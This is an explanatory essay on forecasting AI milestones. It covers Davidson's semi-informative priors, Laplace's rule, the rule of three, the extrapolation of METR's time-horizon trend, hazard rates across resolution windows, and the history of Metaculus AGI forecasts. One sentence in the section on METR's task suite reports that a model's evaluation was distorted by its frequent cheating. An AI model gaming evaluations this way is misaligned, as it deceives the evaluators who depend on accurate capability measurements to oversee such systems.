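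Two coins can help explain v. We know one is fair and know nothing about the other, so we might give each a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. After ten tails in a row, we would still say about 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule would give 1/12 for the unknown one. A high v suits cases like the fair coin, where the forecaster has good reason to trust the starting estimate, while a low v suits events that could turn out to be either very easy or very hard.

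Davidson chose v by judging which values give sensible updates. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 100 years pass without a success. If the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, this would happen about 37% of the time, so it is only mildly surprising. With v = 10, the estimate falls to 1 in 110, which he finds too small a change, and with v = 0.1 it falls to 1 in 1,100, which he finds far too large. It falls to 1 in 200 with v = 1 and to 1 in 300 with v = 0.5. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

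This is a judgement about what feels reasonable, and Sevilla and Erdil would like a more rigorous justification. It makes little difference when f is low. At f = 1/300, changing v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Choosing v = 1 also has the practical advantage of turning f into a median wait, which is easier to argue about. If f is 1/N, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is exactly 50%, so a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means a median wait of 299 years.

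#### When the record starts and what counts as a trial

The record's start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule and much less when f is low. The table shows the chance of AGI between the start of 2021 and the end of 2036 for four start dates, with v = 1 and yearly trials.

| Start of the record | f = 1/2 (Laplace) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 43% | 12% | 4.8% |
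| 1956, when AI research began | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650, when philosophers began trying to express thought in symbols | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

A forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure, so it makes little difference whether those decades count. In the last row, the start is early enough to make AGI look very unlikely whatever the value of f. Davidson thinks this is misleading, because the calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year today. When he weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 together count as between 139 and 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%.

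Davidson's method also removes most of the dependence on the unit of time, as long as the forecaster derives f from a belief about a fixed period. Suppose someone thinks that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research. With v = 1, this makes f equal to 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is 16/260 in the first case and 192/3,120 in the second, and both are 6.2%. (Davidson also counts trials in researchers' work and in computing power, which makes a larger difference.)

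### The chance of AGI by 2036

Davidson's record runs from 1956 to 2020 and contains 64 failures. The forecast covers the next 16 years, to the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 16/(64 + 16 + 1) = 16/81, or about 20%. With f = 1/300, the probability is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, which is the 4.2% mentioned earlier.

The record affects these two calculations very differently. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. With f = 1/300, they reduce it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the final estimate is low mainly because of the starting assumption.

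This is why Davidson rejects the argument that AGI must be very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried for so long without success. Within his framework, the failures so far can't push the probability much below 5% by themselves. According to Davidson, anyone who wants a lower number has to believe that before research began, AGI already looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. (They could also rely on evidence that he leaves out.)

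His own central estimate is about 8%, higher than 4.2%, with a range of 1% to 18%. It is a weighted average of several versions of the model. He gives an initial weight of 30% to each of three versions, which count trials in calendar years, researchers' work and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He also gives some weight to a record that starts in 2000. The low end combines a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 with a 20% weight on AGI being impossible. The high end uses 1 in 100 and relies mostly on the record that starts in 2000.

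The weights then change according to how well each version predicted the record. This method can include the possibility that AGI is impossible, which Laplace's rule and the time-invariant version both exclude because their chance of success approaches 100% as the period ahead gets longer. In a simple example, the starting weights are 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on the version with f = 1/300. The 64 failures were certain if AGI is impossible, and had a chance of 299/363, or 82%, under the other version. By Bayes' rule, the weight on AGI being impossible rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82), or about 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 77% times the 4.2% that the other version gives, which is 3.2%.

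The same adjustment is useful when forecasting the first solution to a named problem. A conjecture may be false, in which case nobody will ever prove it, so a forecast for a proof should include some probability that the conjecture is false. A question that also accepts a disproof needs a smaller adjustment.

Davidson made his 8% forecast at the end of 2020. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Much of the drop comes from the forecast window being five years shorter. In the basic version with f = 1/300, the chance falls from 16/379 (4.2%) to 11/379 (2.9%).

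Davidson describes his 4.6% as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. It is not a current forecast, because he deliberately excluded all evidence about how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which he acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence available. He also says the method is less useful when people can measure progress towards a goal, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. By that standard, it suits named-problem firsts better than threshold firsts.

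### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Some readers reject the whole model. One critic argued in an online discussion that a first trial of AGI research isn't a clear-cut event, that nobody can give it a sensible probability, and that we could learn nothing about later trials from such a probability anyway. On this view, attempts at an invention don't all have the same chance of success. The earliest have almost none, and the chance stays low until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, when success quickly becomes almost inevitable.

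The history of the electric light seems to support the critic's view that the chance of success changes over time. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced a light bulb, because nobody there understood electricity or could make the parts. By the late nineteenth century, several inventors had working designs. But the example also gives some support to a constant chance, because Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of materials for the filament, and each test had a roughly similar chance of success. The critic replied that a constant chance may describe this last phase but can't describe the whole history of attempts, which is what the model covers.

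Davidson agrees that the chance of success isn't really constant and that AGI was never going to arrive in the first few years. But he argues that his results depend on the inputs and hardly at all on the assumption of a constant chance. To test this, he simulated models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. At first, these models gave a much lower chance of success than his own. After about 50 years, the two kinds of model agreed within a factor of two on the chance of success in the next year, provided they gave the same probability of success in the first 100 years.

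The step-by-step models contain no information about how many steps remain. After decades of work there might be ten left or only one, so the models average over these possibilities and give a probability similar to the simple model's.

This seems to be a good answer to the complaint about the first trial, because it gives f a meaning without requiring us to imagine what could have happened in 1956. A median wait of 299 years has a clear meaning, even if people disagree about whether it is reasonable.

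Davidson's model deals less well with the objection that the true chance of AGI rises as researchers acquire what they need, because the model's estimate falls every year that AGI doesn't arrive. Davidson's simulations show that the two views lead to similar forecasts for someone who doesn't know how far the work has progressed. A forecaster with good evidence that only one step remains should give a much higher probability than the model does, and one who knows that several steps remain should give a lower one.

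### The rule of three

A forecaster who doesn't trust any prior can ask how high the chance of success could be without making the empty record very surprising. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which sets the upper 95% limit for the chance per trial at 3/n after n trials without a success. For example, if none of 300 patients has a serious reaction to a new drug, the upper limit for the rate of serious reactions is about 1%.

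The rule comes from finding the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Like Laplace's rule, this result requires that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success.

For AGI, 64 failures give an upper limit of 3/64, or 4.7% a year. At that limit, the chance of 64 years without AGI is 5%. The 16 years to 2036 are a quarter as long, so the chance of getting through them without AGI is the fourth root of 0.05, or 47%. The upper limit for AGI by 2036 is therefore 53%. This counts against a 90% forecast made in 2020 on the assumption of a constant annual chance, but it is consistent with nearly all other forecasts.

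The rule gives no best estimate. It also gives no lower limit above zero, because a record without a success is always compatible with an event that can't happen.

The rule of three doesn't give a 95% probability that p is below the limit. The 5% is the chance of seeing the record if p equals the limit, and turning that into a probability for p requires a prior. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, 3/65 instead of 3/64, so anyone who reads the rule as "95% certain that the annual chance is below 4.7%" has in effect adopted the prior that Davidson criticises. Someone who started with f = 1/300 and v = 1 would have considered an annual chance above 4.7% almost impossible before the record began. For the next year, the uniform prior gives 1 in 66 and the other gives 1 in 364. Both are below the limit, so the rule can't help to choose between them.

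## How should fast progress change the estimate?

Davidson's basic model gives AGI the same chance of arriving in 1957 as in 2027, even though only a few researchers worked on AI in 1957 and their computers were far weaker than a modern phone. When effort and capability are growing, a constant hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet) tends to be too high for the early years and too low for the later ones.

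### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson deals with this by changing what counts as a trial. In one version of his model, a trial is a fixed percentage increase, such as 1%, in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. In another, it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems.

If these totals grew by the same percentage every year, each year would contain the same number of trials and the change would make little difference. But Davidson expected them to grow unusually fast after 2020, so the years ahead would contain more trials. Suppose the 16 years to the end of 2036 contain as many trials as 32 average years of the record. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI then rises from 16/379, or 4.2%, to 32/(300 + 64 + 32 − 1) = 32/395, or 8.1%.

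Davidson's own results for AGI by 2036 show a similar effect. The low, central and high columns correspond to first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 per calendar year.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the record starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

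The higher estimates depend on a second forecast, of how fast research and computing power will grow, so any error in that forecast carries over into them. In 2021, Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because they left out current AI capabilities. As AI systems improve, the same omission could make those probabilities too low.

The model also spreads its probability fairly evenly over the trials, so it can't put most of that probability on a particular two or three years. Doing so is often reasonable when the milestone is the first time a measure crosses a threshold.

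### Finding the crossing date

When a milestone is the first crossing of a threshold, a forecaster can measure how far the best systems are from the threshold and how quickly they are approaching it. A widely used scale for this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that predicts the system's success rate from the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 80%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them.

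*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the scale, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. According to METR, the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve would allow for an eventual plateau, but METR had seen no slowdown. Without one, small differences in the data greatly change the estimated height of the plateau.

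With a constant doubling time, the wait is

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

One example milestone is the first AI system with an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, or 1.37 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, reaching 8 hours would take 5.5 months, until late October 2026. If it doubles every 7 months, it would take 9.6 months, until late February 2027.

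The two dates are only four months apart because the threshold was already close. Reaching an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 9.3 doublings, and the same two doubling times would then give June 2029 and October 2031. The blogger Zvi also argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift AI timelines by a lot.

### From a date to a probability

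Extrapolating a trend gives a date when it would reach the milestone. To turn that date into a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how far off the slope and starting level could be, and how likely the trend is to break.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend seems fairly robust to problems with the data on how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for times based on very few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of which years to fit matters much more, since it can change the doubling time from 7 months to 4.

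The level of the horizons is less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction. An "8-hour" system might then actually handle tasks much longer or shorter than 8 hours, but the published crossing date would change only if METR corrected the error.

Measurement noise can change the date when a milestone is reported. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The highest score probably reflects some luck, so a forecast that starts from the latest record will be slightly too early. Starting from the fitted line is safer. However, several companies keep releasing models, and one lucky measurement is enough for a milestone to be reported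 as reached.

The trend could also speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

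METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is evidence that progress has sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index of benchmark scores. METR attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A forecaster should take a faster trend seriously without treating it as established.

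To combine these uncertainties, suppose a forecaster in May 2026 gives a 50% chance to a doubling time of 4 months, 35% to 7 months and 15% to a slowdown to 14 months. Suppose also that, because of noise, the number of doublings still needed is normally distributed with a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.7. All of these inputs are invented for illustration.

The end of 2026 was 7.8 months away, enough for 1.95 doublings at the fastest pace. That is 0.83 standard deviations more than required, which corresponds to an 80% chance that the trend crosses in time. The forecaster repeats this calculation for each pace and deadline, then takes a weighted average of the results.

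| Deadline | Doubling in 4 months (weight 50%) | Doubling in 7 months (weight 35%) | Doubling in 14 months (weight 15%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 80% | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| End of June 2027 | Over 99% | 80% | 29% | 82% |
| End of 2027 | Over 99% | 98% | 53% | 92% |
| End of 2028 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% | 99% |

For the earliest deadline, the forecast depends mainly on how likely the fast trend is. For the end-of-2027 deadline, almost all the remaining doubt comes from the possible slowdown, so choosing between 4 and 7 months more carefully would hardly change the forecast.

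### What the LEAP panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of the same crossing, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three dates are much later than the trend suggests.

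When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, so reaching 8 hours required 2.4 doublings. Reaching 8 hours at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of about 23 months, and reaching it at the end of 2028 implies about 13 months. Both rates are far slower than any in METR's record.

The experts' short-term forecast was much closer to the trend. They expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies doubling about every 7 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in September 2027, over three years before the date they gave. Some may have expected a sharp slowdown, and the medians of two questions may not describe any one person's view. It is also easy to answer one question about a level and another about a date without checking that the answers agree.

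The short-term forecast was soon out of date. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Mythos Preview that was already within 20 minutes of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

### Whether METR's tasks can still measure the crossing

When METR added Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This warning matters even for an 80% horizon of 8 hours, because the 80% and 50% horizons come from the same fitted curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR figures for GPT-5 that put the 80% horizon at 25 minutes and the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times as long. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 44 hours. It would succeed on nearly every task in the suite, leaving too few failures to locate the curve.

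The longest tasks are also the least well measured. In the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more had human times based on actual attempts.

Later evaluations ran into other problems. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five demanding tasks instead of the full suite.

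METR published a new set of results on 20 November. The post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make it easier to measure when a model crosses the 8-hour mark, but they also change the test, so a forecaster needs to know whether a question accepts results from the new suite.

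The 80% horizon can also be estimated indirectly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Naam compares the horizons this rule predicts with success rates on real work inside AI companies. The predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon of about 16 minutes, and 41 times Google's of about 9 minutes. That puts the predictions at roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google on METR's scale.

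If the rule still holds for these models, the first crossing had probably happened by November 2026, close to the date implied by the 4-month doubling time. Naam argues that such a crossing would be little evidence about real research work, where tasks are messier and the same models reach 80% reliability only on those that take minutes.

### How often do trends jump?

A fitted trend can't be used to predict a sudden jump, but history gives some idea of how common jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for jumps in 37 technological trends. The search found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five that added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from their trends by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to conclude much from them.

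The ten largest jumps fall in about nine of the 37 trends, or roughly a quarter. Many of the trends cover centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year is much lower. If the trends averaged 150 years each, which is only a guess, ten jumps in 5,550 years of trends would be about 1 in 555 a year. Even that may be too high for a typical trend, because AI Impacts searched for jumps and, according to Discover, offered people between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

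Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the fitted curve. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically, as warships of the period seemed to be.

Some jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Anyone tracking both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. An AI forecaster can similarly look for a method that is improving quickly but can't yet attempt the benchmark.

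These historical rates are little help in estimating the chance of the small jumps that matter for the 8-hour threshold. At a 7-month doubling time, a jump of ten years' progress would multiply the horizon by more than 100,000. A model only 1.37 doublings ahead of the trend would cross the threshold immediately, but that jump would be too small for AI Impacts' study to count. The distance of earlier models from METR's own trend line is a better guide to jumps of this size.

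### Where the method gets weaker

A forecaster could assume that AI systems will settle a named conjecture once they reach some time horizon, but nobody knows which one. If it could be anywhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours, the range covers about ten doublings. Even if the trend itself is certain, the date when AI systems reach that horizon could vary by more than three years with a doubling time of 4 months, and by nearly six years with a doubling time of 7 months.

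The trend may also not apply to the skill needed to solve the problem. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Mathematics is easier to train models on because a computer can check a proof. But finding a promising approach to a famous conjecture may depend on judgement that the software tasks don't measure. Growth in capability is a good reason to raise a historical base rate for named problems, but it doesn't give a precise date.

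Some milestones count as reached only when people declare them, and forecasters can't predict that decision from capability trends. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, they expected this to happen in 2050, twenty years after their date for the 8-hour threshold.

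## How does the resolution window change the probability?

In the worked example on METR's time horizons, moving the deadline from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 raised the chance that a model would reach an 8-hour horizon from 54% to 92%. Both probabilities were calculated from a trend. More often, a forecaster has only a probability for one window and needs to convert it into a probability for another.

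### Converting between windows

If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that the event happens within a time T is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

The exponential term is the chance of getting through the whole window without the event. Turning the formula round gives the hazard rate behind a forecast:

λ = −ln(1 − P)/T

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance within 12 months. Then λ is −ln(0.7), or 0.357 a year. We can also calculate the chance for a window k times as long without λ, using 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the chance for the original window. For half a year, k is 1/2, so the chance is 1 − √0.7, or 16.3%.

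| Window | Constant hazard | Simple proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 months | 16.3% | 15% |
| 12 months | 30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 51% | 60% |
| 5 years | 83% | 150% |

Scaling the probability in proportion to the window works well enough for shorter windows, but it fails badly for longer ones.

The formula can also be used to find the yearly chance that a forecast implies. In June 2026, forecasters on the Metaculus question about an AI independently solving a Millennium problem gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030, and their median date was December 2035. The 26.5% implies an 8.4% chance per year, while the median implies 7.0%. Anyone who expects AI to keep improving would normally expect the yearly chance to rise, but here it falls slightly. With only 17 forecasters, the difference may not mean much.

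### What quiet months should do to a forecast

The same formula determines how a forecast should fall as its deadline approaches. If six of the 12 months pass without the event or any relevant news, the 30% forecast should drop to 16.3%.

This doesn't mean the original 30% was too high. The forecaster should have given the event a 16.3% chance of happening in the first half of the year, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and an 83.7% chance of not happening by then, which would lower it to 16.3%. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average 30%.

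A constant hazard is often the wrong assumption for AI. If the hazard doubles every six months, the second half of the year carries two thirds of the total risk, so a 30% one-year forecast should fall only to 21% after six months without the milestone. If the forecaster doesn't know the hazard, those six months are also evidence that it is low, so the forecast should fall a little faster than under a known constant hazard. For example, the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives 12/(28 + 12) = 30% for the next year when a milestone has gone 28 months without a success. After six more months without a success, it gives 6/(34 + 6) = 15% for the rest of that year.

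| Quiet months so far | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles every six months | Unknown hazard, 28 earlier months of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| 6 | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| 9 | 9% | 13% | 8% |
| 11 | 3% | 5% | 3% |

The probability falls in all three columns. Without news, the probability for a fixed deadline can't rise, however quickly the hazard is growing, because each month that passes leaves less time for the milestone to happen. A forecast for "the next 12 months" can rise because its deadline keeps moving. With the doubling hazard, it would rise from 30% to 51% after six months without news.

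When somebody raises a forecast for a fixed deadline, news must have outweighed the time lost since the previous forecast. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of AI-assisted scientific results in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

The hazard can also be highest at the start. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* counts four presidential assassinations in 58 terms, or about 7%, but only one of them came more than 288 days into a term. That one case gives a probability of 1.7% for the rest of a term after day 288, while a constant hazard would give about 5.5%. The paper's final estimate is 3.5%, which seems sensible with only four cases. The chance of AI solving an open problem in mathematics may also be highest soon after a new model's release, since that is when people tend to try the model on such problems.

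### Do people take the window into account?

Researchers in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament tested this in early 2012, when Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was fighting a growing rebellion. They asked one randomly chosen group how likely the government was to fall within three months, and asked a separate group the same question about six months.

Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Taken together, these numbers imply that if Assad survived the first three months, he had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Under a constant hazard, 40% over three months becomes 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, fairly close to the 28% that a constant hazard would predict from their first number. (Assad fell in December 2024, so the answer was No for both windows.)

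Daniel Kahneman had predicted the ordinary forecasters' mistake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. He argued that people replace a hard question with an easier one. They weigh the arguments for and against a collapse, which are the same for both windows, instead of estimating the chance of a collapse within a given time. The Assad result was unusually extreme. In the other cases that Barbara Mellers and her colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters adjusted for the window, but not enough.

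One remedy is to forecast several windows at once. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for AI forecasters that recommend estimating the chance of a bankruptcy over one, two and five years together. The instructions also suggest that a 40% chance within 12 months might mean a 10% chance within three months. A constant hazard rate would give 12%, so 10% is a reasonable approximation.

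Forecasters may also have an incentive to overstate the chance of an early event. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compared Metaculus questions about events with a fixed date, such as an election, with questions about events that can happen at any time before a deadline, such as a resignation. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date happened, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time.

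Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to impatience. If the event happens early, forecasters who gave it a high probability get their points early, but if it never happens, those who gave it a low probability have to wait until the deadline for theirs. Someone who believes in a 20% chance, and values points from an early event 50% more than points at the deadline, does best by reporting 27%.

The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's answers across the two kinds of question. Impatience may not fully explain the gap. Forecasters would have to value early points about 60% more than late ones to report 25% when the true probability is 17.1%, which seems a lot unless the questions run for many years. Forecasters who forget to lower their numbers as the deadline approaches would produce the same pattern, and neither adjustment rules this out. Only 3%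 of the forecasts on events that could happen at any time concerned AI, so the size of the bias for AI milestones is uncertain.

### Four dates for one achievement

A deadline can fall between four different dates: when the capability exists, when somebody announces it, when others verify it, and when an official body recognises it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has separate dates for each:

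- The proof existed at some point before 20 November 2026, but outsiders can't easily establish when.
- Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 November.
- The Lean organisations certified it the next day. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November.
- The Clay Institute has not recognised it, and its two-year rule prevents it from doing so before late 2028.

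With a deadline at the end of November 2026, a question about an announcement or a computer check would resolve Yes, and a question about the prize would resolve No. Verification can take more than one step, and mathematicians still have to understand the argument. That should be easier now that Anthropic has cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*.

A required delay shortens the useful part of the window. Suppose a problem has a 30% chance per year of being solved, and official recognition always comes two years after the solution. The chance of a solution within three years is 66%, but the chance of official recognition in that time is only 30%, because the solution has to come in the first year. Once somebody has published a solution, the 30% annual chance no longer matters, and the forecast depends on how long the reviewers will take.

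The gap between the first two dates can also be long, because a company may keep a result secret or nobody may bother to demonstrate it. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, points out that Metaculus' dates for AGI refer to when the public learns of a system, not when it exists. One forecaster had expected a long gap because the criteria combine language tests with a video game, and researchers might never care about doing both in one system. In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that handled both text and games, and this forecaster moved their prediction from 2034 to 2026.

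### Choosing a design

A question with a single deadline is easy to understand, but it gives the probability of arrival by only one date. Traders on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* once gave it a 29% chance. That price was compatible with a low, steady hazard and with near-certain arrival in early 2026. The price reflected doubts about both the timing and the rules. One trader bet on No because of the video game test and the requirement for a single system.

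Forecasts for several deadlines, with the same criteria for each, can be used to calculate a milestone's probability in each year. Suppose forecasters give a milestone 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, its chance in 2029 is (45 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 27%. The same calculation gives 17% for 2028 and 18% for 2030, so these forecasters think a bet on No is most likely to lose in 2029.

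When a prediction market lists the same milestone with several deadlines, different people may trade each one, and a later deadline can end up with a lower probability than an earlier one. Those prices are inconsistent, because a milestone reached by the earlier deadline has also been reached by the later one. The latest deadlines also tie up traders' money for years. If the shared resolution criteria turn out to be ambiguous, every question has the same problem.

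With an open-ended date question, forecasters spread their probability over all possible dates and leave some for "later than the last date or never". This produces the whole curve at once, but people usually quote only the median, and it may take decades to find out how good the forecast was. Impatience can also make forecasters report earlier dates. If an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, the median is five years away, but by Hoga and Lehmann's formula, a forecaster who discounts future points by 10% a year would report 3.8 years.

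Short repeated windows, such as a new question every month, measure the hazard directly and produce results quickly, but nearly all of them resolve No, which makes forecasters hard to compare. If the true chance is 3% a month, someone who always says 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, and someone who always says 0% has 0.0300, which is only slightly worse. There is a 48% chance that the event still hasn't happened after two years, and the 0% forecaster would then have a perfect score.

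Forecasters can also get a quick answer by predicting a later forecast. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) opened in July 2020 for predictions of the AGI date that the site's best forecasters would give in July 2022. The community's median was May 2035, and the answer was June 2030, earlier than the community's lower quartile. This tested whether people could predict changes of opinion, but it couldn't show whether June 2030 was a good forecast for AGI.

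### A date that keeps moving

The best-known open-ended question about AI is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus. A weakly general system has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* warned that a system could do all of this and still be far from able to automate all human work.

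| Date of the forecast | Median | Time until the median | Middle half of the distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | About 12 years | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | About 25 years | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | About 14 years | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
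| 24 March 2023 | Around mid-2025 | Just over 2 years | | Leong |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | 24 months | | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | November 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

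In the 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later. A median moves later even if forecasters learn only that the event hasn't happened yet, so the shift alone doesn't show that they were losing confidence or had been proved wrong. Under a constant hazard with a median wait of two years, for example, the median is always two years away, so it moves one month later every month.

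In August 2025, the forecasters put 25% of their probability before 9 January 2026 and, by interpolation, about 34% before 20 June 2026. If no system had qualified by 20 June, we should remove that 34%, which moves the median to about the old 67th percentile, in spring 2029. The actual median on 20 June was June 2028, earlier than the passage of time alone would suggest, so the forecasters had, if anything, become more optimistic.

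The probability for a fixed date is a better way to see whether opinions have changed. In August 2025, the forecasters gave a 75% chance that the milestone would arrive before June 2030. By June 2026 they gave about 64%, almost exactly what you would expect after ten uneventful months. By late October the figure was back above 75%, a rise that requires news or a change of mind. It followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, though the timing doesn't prove that Astra caused it.

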